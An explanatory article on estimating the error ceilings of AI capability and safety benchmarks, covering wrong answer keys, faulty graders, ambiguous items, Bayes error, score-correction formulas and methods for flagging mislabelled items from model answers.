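# Estimating error ceilings on AI capability and safety evaluations

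## Why a perfect system may not score 100%

An evaluation of an AI system consists of a set of questions or tasks, a way of scoring the responses, and a total score, usually the percentage counted as correct. Researchers use these scores to compare systems and track progress, and developers use some of them to decide whether a model can do something dangerous. On many evaluations, a system that answered as correctly as anyone could would still lose points. A score below 100% therefore doesn't always mean the system made mistakes, though most readers assume it does. The score such a system would get on average is the evaluation's ceiling. With an estimate of the ceiling, a reader can tell how much of the gap between a model's score and 100% comes from the model and how much from the test.

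Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a widely used set of some 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, includes a question about how US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) change when an entertainment system made in China is imported into the United States. The answer marked as correct is that both fall. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave the question to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All twelve answered that net exports fall and GDP does not change, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

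The models are right, because GDP measures domestic production and imports are produced abroad. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) explains that the minus sign in front of imports in the textbook formula misleads people. The price of a $30,000 imported car is added under consumption and subtracted under imports, for a net effect of zero. Scoring against the recorded answer, however, marks all twelve models wrong. Yue and Vance found 69 questions, out of 5,406, on which all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the recorded one. They could settle 63 of these cases. The recorded answer was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61.

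An *item* is one question or task together with whatever scores it. The *answer key* is the recorded answer, label or set of software tests that responses are checked against. The *grader* is the person, program or model that does the checking. A *faulty item* is one whose scoring can mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, because of a fault in the question, the key or the grader. The Stanford AI Lab sorts bad questions the same way in a post on flawed benchmarks. A perfect system can also lose points when nobody has made a mistake, because competent people may disagree about the answer or the question may not contain enough information to determine it.

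### Where the points go

Most wrong answer keys come from mundane mistakes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole collection contains errors of some kind. In college chemistry, software had split some multi-line questions so that the end of the question became option A and the real option D disappeared. The key for one logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the second is the same formula without the brackets. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into later benchmarks whose builders had reused them. Researchers call the differences between recorded labels and correct ones *label noise*. It can be uneven across subjects. Gema and colleagues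 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, while most of the econometrics questions were fine.

A perfect system may lose more points to ambiguous and underspecified questions than to wrong answer keys. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of 612 medical questions in which Claude Opus 5.5 judged each key and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined every complaint. Of the 125 complaints that survived, 25 concerned wrong or outdated keys, 37 concerned questions where another option was equally defensible, and 63 concerned ambiguous or flawed questions. These proportions may not hold for medical tests in general, because the judges were models, not physicians, and most of the questions were ones that strong models had missed or disagreed about.

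Questions often omit information needed to answer them. An MMLU econometrics item refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in the question, and the law items assume US jurisdiction without saying so. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) includes questions about a specific legal instrument, such as Resolution No. 368 of 2014, that the models never received. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) lists 27 groups of repeated exam questions whose official answer keys seemed to conflict between printings. Only two were real conflicts. In fourteen others, the questions were about a figure, such as a heart trace or a ventilator waveform, that was missing from the text, and the keys differed because the figures were different.

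A defective grader rejects correct answers to good questions. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, exact matching rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key read "entire_limb", and rejected a range written with a dash of the wrong length. After the developers rewrote such items as choices from a list, every model's score without the policy text rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of that gain may come from the list making the questions easier. On one rewritten item, the number of models answering correctly rose from 0 to 27 out of 28, which could be due to better grading or an easier question.

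Grader faults can affect some models more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a scoring program that ignored the line on which the prompt had asked for the answer and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. A model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong lost the point. On one measurement, this fault alone gave a fine-tuned version of a model a spurious 29.8-point advantage. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that such faults are also laborious to find, because a reviewer has to read the responses as well as the question and the answer key.

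People also disagree about the answers to some items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines VQA v2, a set of questions about images, each answered by ten annotators. The official answer to one question is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten gave. For another it is "photoshop", which one gave; the models answered camouflage, genetics and zebra. At most three of the ten annotators gave the official answer on 13% of all questions, and on 53% of the questions that every model failed. Some of these differences are probably just in wording, but authorities also disagree on substance. Gema and colleagues found an MMLU item about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013, where one reputable source supports the answer key and another contradicts it.

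Researchers measure such differences by *inter-annotator agreement*, which is how often people give the same item the same label, sometimes corrected for chance agreement. This measure leads to a related limit, the *noise ceiling*, which is the highest agreement with human data that a model could reach, given how much those data vary.

### When the input does not settle the answer

The remaining cause, which is independent of keys, graders and opinions, is that the available information may not determine the answer. Suppose a forecaster sees tonight's weather data, and it rains the day after 70% of nights with exactly that data. The best answer is "rain", which is wrong 30% of the time. No forecaster, however skilled, can do better with the same data.

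This limit, called the *Bayes error*, is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels. For questions with two possible labels, the standard way to calculate it is to take the probability of the less likely label for each input and average over the inputs (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*). The probability that an input belongs to a class is its *soft label*, which researchers often approximate by the share of annotators who chose that class. For a fair coin, each side has a probability of one half, so the Bayes error is 50%. For "Is 91 a prime number?" it is zero, because the question has only one correct answer, even if a weak system gets it wrong. The same is true of a hard factual question that no existing system can answer.

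Bayes error depends on what information the system has. It would fall if the forecaster could see the next morning's radar images. Overlooking this can mislead researchers who estimate the limit from human votes, as Ushio and colleagues show with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The original labels in effect describe the pictures before they were shrunk. A later project collected about 50 votes per picture from people who saw only the shrunken versions and were therefore less sure. Bayes error computed from those votes is higher than an actual model's error rate on the original labels, which would be impossible if the votes and the labels described the same task.

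Bayes error is also defined relative to the labels given, even if some are wrong. If an annotator flips 5% of the labels at random on a clear-cut task, the Bayes error is 5% against the annotator's labels and zero against the correct ones. Anyone quoting a Bayes error should therefore say which labels it refers to.

The causes differ in a perfect system's expected score on an affected item and in whether anyone can address them.

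| Cause | What a perfect system earns on the item, on average | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Nothing | Correct the key |
| Two equally good options, only one on the key | About half the credit | Accept both, or reword the question |
| Missing figure or document | The value of a guess, about a quarter with four options | Supply the missing material, or drop the item |
| Defective grader | Anything from none to full credit, depending on wording | Fix the grader and rescore the saved responses |
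| Competent people disagree | At most, the chance that the key holds the likeliest answer | Score against the spread of answers, or drop the item; the disagreement remains |
| Outcome the input does not determine | The probability of the likeliest outcome | None, as long as the input stays the same |

A wrong answer key limits scores only until someone fixes it. If the key to the import question were corrected, all twelve models would gain a point without having changed. But the forecaster would still get three in ten questions wrong, however carefully someone checked the key.

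### Ceiling and maximum score

The *ceiling* is the expected score of a system that answers every item as correctly as the available information allows. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, uses the word differently. There, a model's "capability ceiling" is the best the model can do, which is a property of the model rather than the test.

The ceiling is also not the highest score anyone could get. That is the *maximum score*, and it includes points for reproducing wrong keys. Take a test of 100 items, all of them clear, with six wrong keys. A system that answers everything correctly scores 94. A system that has memorised the whole key scores 100. A third system, which gets 90 of the 94 sound items right and has memorised the six bad keys, scores 96, and so beats the perfect system while knowing less. (The maximum can itself fall short of 100%,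 if a grader is so broken that no response to some item passes.)

Models may have memorised some answer keys, because benchmarks are public and models train on public text. *Contamination* is the exposure of a model during training to the items or answers on which it is later tested. Wrong keys help to detect it, because a model that works out its answers should do badly on items with wrong keys. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty items in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and suggested memorisation as a reason. Land and Bikel found a clearer case among reward models, which are trained to score how good a response is. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed 78% of the time with keys they had detected as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data included 40 million comparisons from public sources, which may have contained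 the items by accident. Its developers may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, towards these particular benchmarks. The response data are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

The same reasoning can show that a model isn't reproducing memorized labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers a task in which the system picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. After experts changed the labels of 211 items, GPT-5.5's answers went from wrong to right on 190 of them and from right to wrong on 5. A model that reproduced the old labels would have lost points. A score above a well-estimated ceiling, however, needs an explanation. Ushio and colleagues name training on the test set as one possible explanation, and luck is another, at least on a short test.

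### Ceiling and sampling error

Scores depend partly on luck because any test is a sample of the questions someone might have asked. A model that would get 90% right over infinitely many similar items may score a little more or less on any particular 100. The usual measure of this *sampling error* is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), for a true success rate p and n independent items. When p is 0.9, the standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 items and 0.3 points for 10,000.

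Faulty keys do not average out in this way. If a process gets 6% of the keys wrong, a test a hundred times longer from the same process will still have about 6% wrong keys. The longer test only measures the lowered score more precisely. In the medical audit, removing the 125 disputed questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points, and a shift in the same direction for every model is hard to attribute to chance. Developers' published error bars usually cover only sampling error, so a narrow bar doesn't show whether a score of 100% was possible.

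### The order of work

The steps in estimating a ceiling are ordered largely by cost. An analyst first calculates how far a supposed share of faulty items would move a score, to see whether the ceiling is worth investigating. The next step is to flag suspect items from the pattern of models' answers, since few teams can pay specialists to read 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Specialists then audit the flagged items, along with a random sample of the others if the team wants an error rate for the whole test. The analyst uses the audit to estimate the ceiling, allowing for the grader's mistakes and for Bayes error where outcomes are uncertain.

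A score just under the ceiling may be a sign of *saturation*, meaning that top scores are too close to each other or to the ceiling to tell models apart. A claim that a model outperforms people depends on a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions, and errors in the answer key lower that score too. Safety tests often compare a model's score with a *rule-out threshold*, below which a developer concludes that the model lacks a dangerous capability. On a test with a maximum score of 70%, a rule-out threshold of 75% would clear every model, however capable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), which estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken, warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

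## How faulty answer keys change a measured score

A test with some wrong keys gives a model two ways to earn a point. It can answer correctly where the key is right, or it can answer incorrectly where the key is wrong and happen to give the same wrong answer. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy (the share of items it answers correctly), *e* the share of items with a wrong key, and *q* the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong key. If the model is as accurate on the items with wrong keys as on the others, then

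observed score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*eq*

The value of *q* depends on the question format. A wrong key on a four-option question marks one of the three incorrect options as correct, so *q* is 1/3 for a model that picks among those three at random. With two options, *q* is 1 because a wrong key must mark the only incorrect option. With free-form answers, *q* is usually close to zero. A perfect system has *a* = 1 and scores 1 − *e*, which is the ceiling when wrong keys are the only fault.

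Suppose a model answers 95% of four-option questions correctly and 8% of the keys are wrong. Correct answers to questions with correct keys contribute 0.95 × 0.92, or 87.4%, to the score. If the model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, matches with wrong keys add 0.05 × 0.08 × 1/3, or 0.1%, so the measured score is 87.5%. According to Su (2024), *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, Lam and Stork (2003) worked out this relation for two classes in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, and Carlotto extended it to several classes in 2009.

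Wrong keys cost strong models more than weak ones. The table below keeps *e* at 8% and *q* at 1/3.

| True accuracy | Observed score | Points lost | Share of apparent errors that are correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 25.0% | 0 | 3% |
| 70% | 65.2% | 4.8 | 16% |
| 90% | 83.1% | 6.9 | 43% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 61% |
| 99% | 91.1% | 7.9 | 89% |
| 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 100% |

Faulty keys don't change the expected score of a model that guesses at random, because a random answer is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. The last column shows why audit results can look alarming. *Stands to Reason* (2025), which tests whether models can recognise idioms, found that annotators accepted a large proportion of the larger models' answers that had been marked wrong. It also warns that this does not mean a large proportion of the dataset is mislabelled. In *How Good Are Frontier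 Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three sets of physics problems and attributed only four to the model and the rest to faults in the benchmark or the grader.

### Recovering the true accuracy

Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy from the observed score *s*:

*a* = (*s* − *eq*) / (1 − *e* − *eq*)

In the example, (0.8753 − 0.0267) / 0.8933 recovers 0.95. Dividing the observed score by the ceiling is quicker and gives 95.1% here. This shortcut works less well for weak models, since more of their points come from accidental matches. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would score 38.4%, and the shortcut would give 41.7%.

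The correction also magnifies sampling error. In the example, about 2.9 items with keys of this quality give as much precision as one item with a key known to be right. Lam and Stork calculated this ratio for two classes and called it surprisingly low for realistic error rates. A large test with a few bad keys can therefore be more informative than a small clean one, if *e* is known and the assumptions hold.

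The formula applies only to accuracy. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that when the reference labels contain errors, other common measures change with how rare the target class is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the labels are wrong for 2% of the harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones. The labels then mark 296 messages as harmful, but only 98 of them are harmful. A perfect detector has an accuracy of 98% against these labels, but its recall, the share of messages labeled harmful that it catches, is only 33%.

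### Progress measured against the ceiling

Near the ceiling, the usual comparison of raw error rates understates progress. If a new model raises the score from 90% to 91%, the raw error rate falls by a tenth, from 10% to 9%. But if the ceiling is 92%, the gap to the ceiling halves, from two points to one, because the new model makes half as many mistakes of its own.

This holds whatever the value of *q*. The inverse formula puts a model's true error rate at (ceiling − *s*) / (1 − *e* − *eq*), and the denominator is the same for both models. The share of its own errors that the new model has eliminated is therefore

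(new score − old score) / (ceiling − old score)

The share of errors removed is very sensitive to the ceiling. The same one-point gain removes a fifth of the errors if the ceiling is 95%, two thirds if it is 91.5%, and all of them if it is 91%. A claim that a model has halved the remaining errors on a nearly solved test therefore depends on the ceiling estimate being accurate to within a fraction of a point.

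### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard items, but people who write answer keys probably make more mistakes on hard questions, and so do models. Suppose the model in the example gets 97% of the sound items right but only 72% of those with wrong keys. Its true accuracy is still 95%, but its observed score is 90.0%, because fewer of its correct answers are marked wrong than the formula assumes. The inverse formula would then put its accuracy at 97.7%, while the ceiling stays at 92%.

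A benchmark made only of items that existing models fail can have a much higher share of wrong labels than the dataset it came from. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measured this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, which researchers have relabelled twice. By one relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in the experiment got wrong. Only 11% of these images have a correct label and show a single labelled object, which is what the builder of a hard benchmark wants. The result doesn't show that hard images have worse labels, because a wrong label makes classifiers fail on easy images too. But an error rate measured on the full dataset can't be assumed to hold for a benchmark made from the items models fail. Human selection can help. The builders of ImageNet-A had people pick out clear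 images after the filtering, and one annotator found 10% of its labels wrong.

Models may also make the same mistakes as the key's author. Both are more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player, so *q* can be far higher than random choice among the wrong options would suggest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, random choice would put *q* near 0.001. Yet when *Hard or Mislabeled?* rescored part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed, the best classifier lost 13% of its original successes, about eight of its 64 points, because it had named things that were not in the picture. It also gained points elsewhere, so its score rose by one point overall. A more lenient rescoring, which added the correct classes but still accepted the original labels, raised its score by eight points. Most of that gain comes from still giving credit for wrong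 labels.

Memorised keys have the same effect as shared misconceptions. Suppose the model in the example has memorised half of the wrong keys. It now gives the correct answer on 91.2% of all items, but its observed score rises to 91.5% and the formula estimates its true accuracy at 99.4%. If it had memorised all of the wrong keys, the estimate would be 103.8%, which is impossible and would at least show that something is wrong.

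Speech recognition provides a direct test because the audio shows the right answer. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for places where the official transcripts of European Parliament recordings contradict the audio, for example by leaving out "thank you" before "Mr. President". A panel of models flagged 1,113 such places, and human annotations supported 93% of them. The highest-scoring open-source models often reproduced the mistaken transcript. Some also transcribed numbers correctly after the researchers had silenced them in the recording. This behavior often weakened on new speakers from the same parliament, so it raised benchmark scores without improving transcription in general.

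The formula holds only if every item has a right answer. If a share *u* of the items has none, true accuracy is defined only on the rest, and a perfect system scores 1 − *e* − *u* plus whatever it gets by chance on the unanswerable items. With 5% wrong keys and 3% unanswerable four-option questions, the ceiling is 92% plus a quarter of 3%, or 92.75%. Counting all 8% as wrong keys would give 92%, which is too low.

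### Bounds that need no independence

An analyst who doesn't trust these assumptions can still bound the true accuracy. On sound items the observed score is correct, so all of the distortion comes from the share *e* with wrong keys. At worst, the model matched every wrong key and deserved none of those points. At best, it answered all of those items correctly and received no credit. Hence

*s* − *e* ≤ *a* ≤ *s* + *e*

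If 8% of the keys are wrong, an observed score of 87.5% is compatible with any true accuracy from 79.5% to 95.5%. The independence estimate of 95% is near the top of this range because it assumes that a strong model answers most of the wrongly keyed items correctly. If the observed score *s* exceeds the ceiling of 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of wrong keys, the upper bound on true accuracy falls to 2 − *s* − *e*. For example, a model that scores 95% under a ceiling of 92% must have matched wrong keys on at least 3% of the items, so its true accuracy cannot exceed 97%. The upper bound is the relevant one when deciding whether a model lacks a dangerous capability.

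Medical researchers face this problem when they judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect one. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) re-examined a rapid COVID-19 test that had missed 15.4% of the people who tested positive on a laboratory PCR test. He assumed that PCR detects 90% of infected people and never gives a false positive. On that assumption, the people PCR detected but the rapid test missed were 13.9% of all infected people. The rapid test may also have missed some or all of the 10% that PCR missed, so its true miss rate was at most 23.9%. It was at least 20%, because few people tested positive on the rapid test alone. If the two tests' errors had been independent, the true miss rate would have been the reported 15.4%, which is below this range.

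These bounds are wide because they use only the number of wrong keys. Once reviewers have identified the wrong keys and the correct answers, the analyst can rescore the responses.

### Uncertainty about the share of wrong keys

In practice *e* is itself an estimate. Suppose specialists check the answer keys for 200 randomly chosen questions and find 16 wrong. The estimate is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 5.0% to 12.6%. For an observed score of 87.5%, the inverse formula gives a true accuracy of 92% at the lower end of that interval. At the upper end, the ceiling is 87.4%, just below the observed score, so the formula gives slightly more than 100%. The observed score is therefore consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 92% to 100%.

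The analyst can approximate the standard error by squaring the contribution from each source of uncertainty, adding the squares and taking the square root. Near the values in the example, each extra point of *e* raises the estimate of *a* by 1.04 points. On a test of 1,000 items, the choice of items contributes about 1.2 points and the audit about 2.0, for a combined standard error of 2.3 points. Doubling the length of the test would reduce this to 2.2 points. Checking another 200 keys instead would reduce it to 1.8, and would probably be much cheaper than writing 1,000 new questions.

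More careful methods exist. Su computes a probability distribution for the accuracy directly, without first guessing the correct labels, because wrong guesses would carry over into the result. Obradović calculates the bounds for every plausible error rate and takes the widest range. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) directs reviewers to the labels that most affect the final score, and its intervals stay valid no matter when the reviewers stop.

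Comparisons between models are less sensitive to errors in *e*. Under the basic formula, the true gap between two models is the observed gap divided by 1 − *e* − *eq*, so an error in *e* affects both models' scores nearly equally. For *e* between 5.0% and 12.6%, an observed gap of two points corresponds to a true gap of between 2.1 and 2.4 points.

### When rankings change

The same division implies that wrong keys shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. Apart from sampling error, a ranking can flip only if the faults affect some models differently from others. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives an example with two filters whose true error rates are 0.5% and 1.0%. Measured against labels that are wrong 6% of the time, the better filter could show an error rate of 5.5% to 6.5% and the worse one 5.0% to 7.0%, so the worse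 filter may score better.

Uneven errors across subjects are enough to cause this. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a perfect classifier keeps the highest expected score if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and the correct label remains the most likely one. This result doesn't guarantee that imperfect models keep their order. Suppose the answer keys are all correct in one half of a test and 57% wrong in the other. Gema and colleagues found that rate in MMLU's virology questions, counting errors of all kinds. Model A answers 80% of the sound half and 95% of the faulty half correctly, while model B answers 90% and 80%. Model A is better overall, by 87.5% to 85%, but it scores 61% and model B scores 64%.

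The best-known study of such reversals is Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used confident learning, a method that compares labels with a model's predictions, to flag suspect labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They had five crowd workers review each flagged example they checked, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers upheld it. They found errors in an average of 3.3% of labels across the test sets, and in about 6% of ImageNet's validation set. These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which suggests an overall rate closer to 20%.

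Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But the ranking changed sharply when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at images for which workers had agreed on a different label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Larger networks had apparently learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes. Some of the reversal may come from the study's design, though, because a ResNet-50 helped flag the images and propose the new labels, which could favour similar networks.

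The researchers then asked how common such images would have to be for the overall ranking to change. They kept the corrected images and removed others at random, which raised the share of corrected images from 2.9%. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when that share reached about 9%, which required removing roughly seven in ten of the other images. The experiment is therefore evidence about datasets noisier than ImageNet, and it doesn't show that the published ImageNet ranking was wrong.

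A later paper, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), found a reversal in model rankings without changing the mix of examples. Experts corrected the labels in four datasets that test whether a text is factually consistent with its source. With the corrected labels, DeBERTa-v3, a small model that the researchers had trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth of nine models. GPT-4, which had no such training, rose from third to first. A model trained on labels from the same source as the answer key can learn that source's mistakes, which gives it an advantage until the key is corrected.

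Most reported changes are smaller. On the rescored part of ImageNet-Hard, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing models' answers to original and reworded questions. The order is least secure among the leading models, where *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* points out that a few memorised labels can decide which of two models ranks higher when they are one point apart. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% before the expert audit and 78.7% and 75.7% afterwards. The gap grew from a quarter of a point to three points, whereas it would have stayed under half a point if the faults had affected both models equally.

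## Finding suspect items from model answers

The easiest evidence to get about an answer key is the answers that models have already given. If several strong models choose the same option and the key marks a different one, the models share a mistake, the key is wrong, or both. Yue and Vance compared twelve models on MMLU and found 69 questions on which all twelve agreed on an answer that differed from the key. They could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' answer was also wrong in two of the 63. One question had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a third option.

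Even if the key were right in all six unsettled cases, the rule's *precision*, the share of flagged items that are faulty, would be 63 out of 69, or 91%. Its *recall*, the share of faulty items that it flags, is much lower. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 questions. According to EconoTimes, the models were unanimous against only 34 of these 85 keys, or 40%. The rule misses a faulty item if even one model dissents, and a model may give the wrong answer in the key because it has memorised it, as Gema and colleagues suspected of some models. The rule probably misses ambiguous questions too, since models tend to give different answers to them.

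### Estimating how many faults the rule missed

We can use the recall figure to estimate how many faults nobody has found yet. MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of the 69 disputes, and Yue and Vance confirmed faults in 29 of the other 35. If unanimity also catches 40% of the wrong keys outside the earlier review, the total there is 29 / 0.4, or about 73, of which about 44 are still undetected. Adding those 73 to the 85 known ones gives about 158 wrong keys in 5,406 questions, or 2.9%.

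Ecologists count fish the same way. They mark one catch, return it to the lake, and see what share of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that a fish caught once is as likely as any other to be caught again. Wrong keys probably violate this assumption, because both experts and models notice blatant mistakes more easily. If so, the rule catches less than 40% of the remaining faults, and the true number is above 73.

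The recall figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 85 known faults. Its 95% interval is about 30% to 51%, which implies 57 to 96 wrong keys outside the earlier review. If the six unsettled disputes are also faults, the central estimate rises from 73 to 88.

### When models share a mistake

When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, their agreement is stronger evidence that the key is wrong if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose 2% of keys are wrong and three models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will almost never all pick the same wrong option, so when all three agree on an answer other than the key, there is a 99% chance that the key is wrong. If the three models always give the same answer, they provide no more evidence than one model, and the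 chance is only about 16%.

When two models both disagree with the answer key, they often, but not always, choose the same option. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that this happened in 64–74% of such cases when it compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. After the researchers shuffled the answers across questions, the figure was 26–27%. Some of this overlap must come from wrong keys, since two models that answer a wrongly keyed question correctly also count as making the same mistake. The models' usable answers were unanimous against the key on 134 questions, or 8.9% of the set, and the paper lists these for people to check.

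Hard questions seem to produce more false alarms. All twelve models in *From Small to Large* were marked wrong on 107 of its medical questions, and at least eight models gave the same answer on 94 of these. The audit upheld a complaint about 59 of the 94, or 63%. That is well below the rate Yue and Vance found, and it may still be too high, because the auditors were models and could share the other models' misconceptions. Agreement on an answer that differed from the key was still a much better sign of a problem than disagreement among models. The audit upheld complaints about only 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models gave different answers.

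A comparison group helps show whether a signal identifies faulty questions. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, audited the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models answered correctly and 20 of the 31 that all 21 answered correctly. If reviewers object to both groups equally often, the models' failures don't help locate the faulty questions.

### Fitting a curve to each item

Unanimity gives every model the same weight, although an objection from the strongest models should count for more than one from the weakest. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, takes account of this. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters per item, in which the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

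*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

The letters are the usual ones in that field, so *a* no longer means accuracy.

- θ is the model's ability, on a scale where the average model is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the probability changes as ability passes *b*.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* increases.
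- *c* is the lower asymptote, the probability of a match for a very weak model. With four options and random guessing it is about 1/4.
- *d* is the upper asymptote, the probability of a match for an arbitrarily strong model.

On a sound item, *d* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models settle on the correct answer and stop matching the key, so *d* should be close to 0. The table shows both cases for an item with *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1/4.

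| Model's ability θ | Chance of matching a correct key (*d* = 1) | Chance of matching a wrong key (*d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 26% | 25% |
| 0 | 63% | 13% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.4% |

Suppose the weakest of these three models matches the key and the other two don't. That pattern has a 0.1% probability if the key is correct (0.26 × 0.37 × 0.013) and a 21% probability if the key is wrong, so it is about 160 times as likely under a wrong key.

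Land and Bikel's flag is a comparison of this kind. For each item they find the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the models' results with *d* fixed at 1, and then do the same with *d* fixed at 0. They take the logarithm of the probability of the results in each case, average it over the models, and subtract:

Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1)

A positive Δℓ means the pattern of model answers fits a wrong key better than a correct one. Real values are much smaller than the example suggests, because each hypothesis gets its own best-fitting curve. The researchers manually reviewed every item with Δℓ above 0.05, except those from one expert-written benchmark.

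Letting *d* vary and flagging the items with low values works less well, because *d* was practically 1 in about two thirds of the fits, which leaves no way to rank those items. The fit can also settle on a poor solution. One mislabelled item received a *d* of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, but the forced comparison flagged it. To keep faulty items from distorting the ability scale, Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities from items whose results follow the general ranking, then hold those abilities fixed.

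They applied the method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. They first dropped the items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because these have no curve to fit. The models were right on most of these. The researchers read the 27 items that all the models got wrong, and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste. That fits the MMLU result, although several of the 22 are variants of the same question.

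Excluding matters of taste, 95% of the 200 items with the highest Δℓ were mislabelled. A simpler rule that ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key reached 91.5%, so curve fitting found about seven more mislabelled items in 200. Counting disagreements from all the models equally gave 73.5%. Most of the improvement over equal counting therefore comes from relying on the strongest models, which doesn't require curve fitting.

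These percentages depend on reference labels that GPT-5.4 assigned after reading arguments from strong models on both sides, so a misconception common to strong models would count as a success for the method. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but it could still share errors with the remaining models. In their own reading, Land and Bikel found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed the key when either answer was acceptable.

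The method can also flag a correctly keyed item because it has a tempting wrong answer. It flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose keys the researchers assumed to be correct. On these six, weak models guessed more or less at random, while strong models converged on a plausible answer that differed from the key. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, and only someone who knows the science can tell whether the key is wrong. Some of the six keys may be.

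### Correlations and predicted probabilities

*Fantastic Bugs* assumes, as every leaderboard does, that a model's average score summarises what the benchmark measures. If a single ability determines the results, a model that gets one item right should be at least as likely as other models to get any other item right, because the chance of success on each item rises with that ability. An item is therefore suspect if models that get it right tend to do worse on the other items. Truong and colleagues compute three signals of this: the item's average correlation with every other item, a coefficient that compares those associations with what chance would produce, and the item's correlation with the total score.

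One of their examples comes from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The prompt uses "bird" as slang for a woman and asks for a character who fits a negative stereotype. Models that took the word literally and wrote about actual birds scored better on the item than models that understood the slang. The pattern of results reveals this fault, which a reviewer might miss by reading only the question and its scoring rule.

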